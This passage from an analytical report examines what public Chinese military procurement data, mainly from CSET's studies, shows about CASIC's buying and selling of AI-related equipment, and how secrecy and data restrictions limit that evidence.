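| Awards with a keyword in the name | 523 |
| Awards judged to be AI-related | 343 |

The final 343 make up 1.9 percent of the public awards. The last two steps depended on judgment. The researchers searched for 14 terms, including "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", then read the matches and discarded 180 of them, such as "automatic drilling equipment". They kept ready-made drones and intelligent power distribution. They also kept research on using seismic waves to work out how deep a projectile has penetrated, which many engineers would not call AI. "Target recognition" was not one of the 14 terms, so a notice for a target-recognition module would have entered the sample only if its name also contained a word like "algorithm" or "intelligent". This omission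 probably matters more for a missile maker than for most buyers.

The list of top buyers shows five contracts for CASIC's Hubei institute and 82 for CASC. This comparison is unfair to CASIC because CASC's figure combines many subsidiaries, but correcting for this would not close the gap. All 343 notices name a purchaser, and the twelve listed buyers account for 326 of them. Even if other CASIC units had made the remaining 17 purchases, the group's total would be 22, about a quarter of CASC's. The true total must be lower, since the state aircraft maker AVIC, which is not on the list, also bought AI-related equipment that year.

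Readers can narrow this range with CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*, which contains all 343 notices. It is better to search for CASIC's units in Chinese, because the machine translations often garble organization names. It also helps to check both the purchaser field and the intended user field, which is filled in for 232 notices. The original notices are difficult to trace because the PLA blanked out parts of some notices and CSET removed passages that would reveal where it had found them.

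The study does not describe what the Hubei institute bought. One of the AI-related notices it cites is for a "cruise missile and UAV simulation system", which a missile design institute would want, but the study does not name the buyer. The buyer could just as well have been CASC or a naval academy.

The Hubei institute's five AI-related contracts may be more significant than they seem. The PLA's service branches made 188 of the AI-related awards. Other buyers, mainly defense companies and military research institutes, made 155, or about 1 percent of their 14,628 public awards. At that rate, a buyer would need nearly 500 awards to reach five AI-related ones. The Hubei institute therefore either bought a lot of equipment or took more interest in AI than most, though with only five contracts the difference could also be chance.

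CASIC is missing from the study's list of top suppliers, but this is weak evidence that it plays a small role. Most of the 273 suppliers won a single contract, and the top suppliers won only four each. CASC is missing too, even though one of its subsidiaries won the Ground Force's most expensive public AI contract, an $890,000 order for a drone swarm. About a quarter of the suppliers were subsidiaries of state-owned enterprises, and some may belong to CASIC.

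### CASIC as a supplier in 2023 and 2024

In a 2025 study, McFaul and colleagues examined 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024 and found 1,560 winners, 338 of which won at least two contracts. The PLA issued most of the notices and defense companies issued fewer, so the study is much better evidence of what companies like CASIC sell than of what they buy.

CETC won 90 contracts, the most of any SOE. The rest of the top five are CASC, NORINCO, the shipbuilder CSSC and AVIC, each with at least 26. The study counts seven defense SOEs among its leading suppliers, and CASIC could well be sixth or seventh, but the text names only the first five and describes no contract that CASIC won.

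These totals depend on how the researchers credited contracts. If a winner's website named a parent organization, they credited the contract to the parent, and they supplemented the websites with company registration records. This reduced the number of organizations with two or more awards from 439 to 338. The approach makes sense for a group as large as CASIC, whose awards would otherwise be split among hundreds of subsidiaries. However, a CASIC subsidiary that did not mention its parent could be counted as an independent company, which would make CASIC's total too low.

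Similar company names could also have led the researchers to credit contracts to the wrong group. To find more subsidiaries, they looked for single-contract winners whose names began with the same four Chinese characters as a company already on their list. The full names of CASIC and CASC both begin with 中国航天 ("China Aerospace"), so this test alone cannot tell them apart. The endnotes also contain a small sign of confusion. A sentence about CASC's importance as a missile maker cites an Australian database of defense institutions, but the note links to the database's page on CASIC. This doesn't show that any contracts were credited to the wrong group, but the two totals are worth checking against the original notices.

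The study's definition of AI is broader than the one from 2021. It covers any award that "may involve" AI-enabled systems, hardware that could run them, or the collection and processing of data, so an "AI-related contract" in this study may be an order for servers. The words that marked a title as AI-related include "software", "server", "analysis" and "experiment". The words that marked a title as unrelated to AI include "equipment" and the single character 电 ("electricity"), which is also part of the Chinese word for "electro-optical", a common type of missile sensor. A language model also judged each notice, and a person settled any disagreement.

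The two totals, 343 and 2,857, do not show that the PLA's AI purchases grew eightfold, because the later study covers two years instead of eight months and counts different things. In the later study's data, the number of notices rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. The study reports this as a 16 percent increase, but it is 20 percent.

### Small firms and military-civil fusion

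Both studies found that many of the PLA's AI suppliers were small companies from outside the traditional defense industry, which military-civil fusion is meant to encourage. In 2020, 166 of the 273 suppliers were private. Two-thirds of these had opened since 2010, and most had fewer than 50 employees. In 2023 and 2024, nontraditional vendors (companies that do not report state ownership) won more contracts than any other type of supplier, but the SOEs won far more money.

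| Supplier type | Organizations | Contracts | Total value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

The table covers only organizations with at least two awards. The number of SOE contracts is estimated from the total value, the average value, and the share of notices without a price.

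These results are consistent. The typical nontraditional vendor won about three small contracts, while the typical SOE won about ten larger ones. More than half of the SOEs' contract money went to their own research institutes and laboratories, the kind of unit that does much of CASIC's technical work. The table also leaves out 1,222 organizations that won one contract each, which McFaul and colleagues did not sort by type. Together, these organizations won more than two-fifths of all the awards.

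Sun (2026), in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push*, goes further and argues that private firms are "doing most of the delivering". He bases this partly on the CSET study, but he treats the 338 organizations with two or more contracts as if they were all the winners, and he does not mention that SOEs lead in contract value. Public notices also overstate the role of small firms because they mostly leave out the large weapons programs. McFaul and colleagues write that SOEs are still shielded from competition for major weapons, and describe a private company's sale of a complete combat drone to the PLA as one of the first known cases of its kind.

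The studies also do not show that military-civil fusion caused the change. China's technology industry grew quickly in the same years, and many of these companies would probably have looked for military customers anyway. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether the policy was responsible.

Military-civil fusion most likely affects CASIC by changing what it buys. A software firm with 40 employees poses little threat to a company that designs missiles, and may be useful to it. Fedasiuk and colleagues describe the typical private military AI company as dependent on contracts from the police, PLA units and the big defense SOEs. CASIC could continue to design missiles itself and buy simulation software, data processing or parts of a recognition system from such firms.

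There is little direct evidence that CASIC buys AI technology from companies or universities. McFaul and colleagues report that CASIC has a partnership with PIESAT, a satellite-data company that also sells target-recognition software and combat simulations, and a cooperation agreement with Tsinghua University. The source for the PIESAT partnership is a list of partners on the company's own website, which does not show what CASIC bought, if anything. The study also describes contracts that PIESAT and Tsinghua won in military procurement, but it does not connect any of them to CASIC.

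Small suppliers also complicate American sanctions. Of the 273 suppliers in 2020, only 22, or 8 percent, were on the US export-control and sanctions lists that Fedasiuk and colleagues checked. In the 2025 study, the vast majority of nontraditional vendors and research institutions faced no US sanctions. An unlisted company can buy foreign equipment and resell it to a listed one. In August 2020, for example, a Beijing company that distributes American and Japanese measuring instruments won a contract to supply CASC with intelligent sensor equipment. The study does not include the sensors' origin or a similar example for CASIC, but CASIC could use the same route.

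### Requests for proposals

CSET's *Summary of "China's Military AI Wish List"* describes requests for proposals, examined by Probasco and colleagues, in which the PLA sought software to support commanders' decisions, tools to combine data from many sensors, and technology to detect American ships and submarines. Ship detection is relevant to CASIC's business because anti-ship missiles are of little use unless someone can find the ship. But better detection could make CASIC's missiles more effective without CASIC doing any of the AI work.

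A request is evidence of demand, but the PLA may cancel it, receive no good offers, or pay for something that does not work. Most of the requests had fairly small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which is enough time for a software prototype but not for a new missile. CSET thinks the PLA wrote them in such detail to reach commercial companies it does not usually deal with. If so, they were not intended for CASIC, which the PLA already knows and can talk to privately about a missile's requirements.

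### What few public contracts can show

As with patents, a short public record does not show that CASIC does little work on AI. Readers can see from the procurement data how much is hidden.

About a quarter of the tenders from 2020 were confidential or secret, including 12 percent of contract awards and 52 percent of "requirements", the notices in which a buyer states a technical need. Fedasiuk and colleagues write that the PLA's major programs are probably "classified or otherwise not captured" in the data. The prices support this, since the public AI contracts averaged only $240,000 in 2020 and about $256,000 in the later study, which is very little for a weapons program.

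The Rocket Force made only 69 public equipment awards of any kind in those eight months, compared with 1,102 by the Navy. Only four of the 69 were AI-related. A force of its size buys much more than that, so most of its purchases must have been made out of public view. Missile orders are especially unlikely to appear in an open database.

Procurement records would also miss work that CASIC does for itself. If the Third Academy's engineers train a recognition network on the academy's own computers, no one has to issue a tender. CSET estimates more broadly that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, a figure it reached by multiplying AI's 1.9 percent share of public awards by an equipment budget of about $86 billion. Most of those awards came from companies and research institutes, not from the service branches. AI's share of the branches' own awards was 5 percent, which would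 give $4.3 billion. Neither estimate shows how much money reaches CASIC.

Secrecy does not fully explain the difference, since CASC also makes missiles and has secrets to keep, yet it made 82 public AI-related purchases. CASC's satellite work is probably part of the explanation, because many of the CASC purchases that the study describes were for satellites. Still, the 2020 records suggest that CASIC bought much less AI-related equipment on the open market than CASC did. They do not show how much CASIC developed itself or bought in secret, and the secrecy is not evidence that the hidden part is large.

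Sun concludes that the volume of procurement is a poor guide to capability. He describes 100 Trust, a company with 266 employees that won some of the PLA's largest contracts for installing the language model DeepSeek. In February 2026, the PLA banned it from military procurement for a year because it had submitted falsified bidding materials. Sun recommends looking at repeat awards, hiring and verified deliveries instead of volume. Outsiders can sometimes track repeat awards and hiring for a company like CASIC, but they can rarely verify deliveries.

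### Chinese restrictions on data

In 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported that China had restricted foreign access to several databases, partly because American think tanks had used them for studies that alarmed Beijing. According to BNN Bloomberg's *China Limits Data After US Research Spurred Alarm, WSJ Says*, one of the studies was CSET's "Silicon Twist", which used thousands of purchasing records to examine the PLA's access to American-designed AI chips.

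Several sources document the restrictions on foreign access to Chinese data. In CSET's *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid on Chinese Data*, a spokeswoman confirmed that the center had received notice in March of changes to its access to CNKI, China's main database of academic journals. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) reported that the company registry Qichacha had begun requiring a Chinese phone number and that Tianyancha, a similar service, opened only for users in mainland China. CSET researchers wrote in TIME that foreigners had also lost access to contracts and patents.

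Beijing's motive is less certain. In a passage that ChinaTalk quotes, the Journal attributes the story to unnamed people. CSET acknowledged that the Journal had named it, and CNAS, which published *Battlefield Singularity*, did the same in *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023), but neither offered its own evidence about Beijing's reasons. Axios' *China data brokers find opportunity amid growing restrictions* (2023) describes the restrictions as a direct response to the think tanks, but also as part of a wider system of data regulation that China had built over several years. Both explanations are plausible, and the think-tank studies may have affected which databases closed first.

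Research on procurement continued after the restrictions. CSET's two latest studies use notices from 2023 and 2024, so CSET still had a source. The 2025 study lacks a set of contracts from January to April 2023, when access to other databases was changing. The restrictions may have caused this gap, but the study does not explain it, and a technical fault could also have been the cause.

The loss of the company registries may matter more for research on CASIC. Fedasiuk and colleagues used Chinese financial and due-diligence platforms to find out who owned each supplier. Without such records, analysts have to rely more on what companies say about themselves, and a CASIC subsidiary with an uninformative name and website becomes harder to recognize. Sun warns that China could close access to military procurement data next. Analysts could then search the 343 notices CSET has already released,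 but they would have no newer purchases by CASIC to compare them with.
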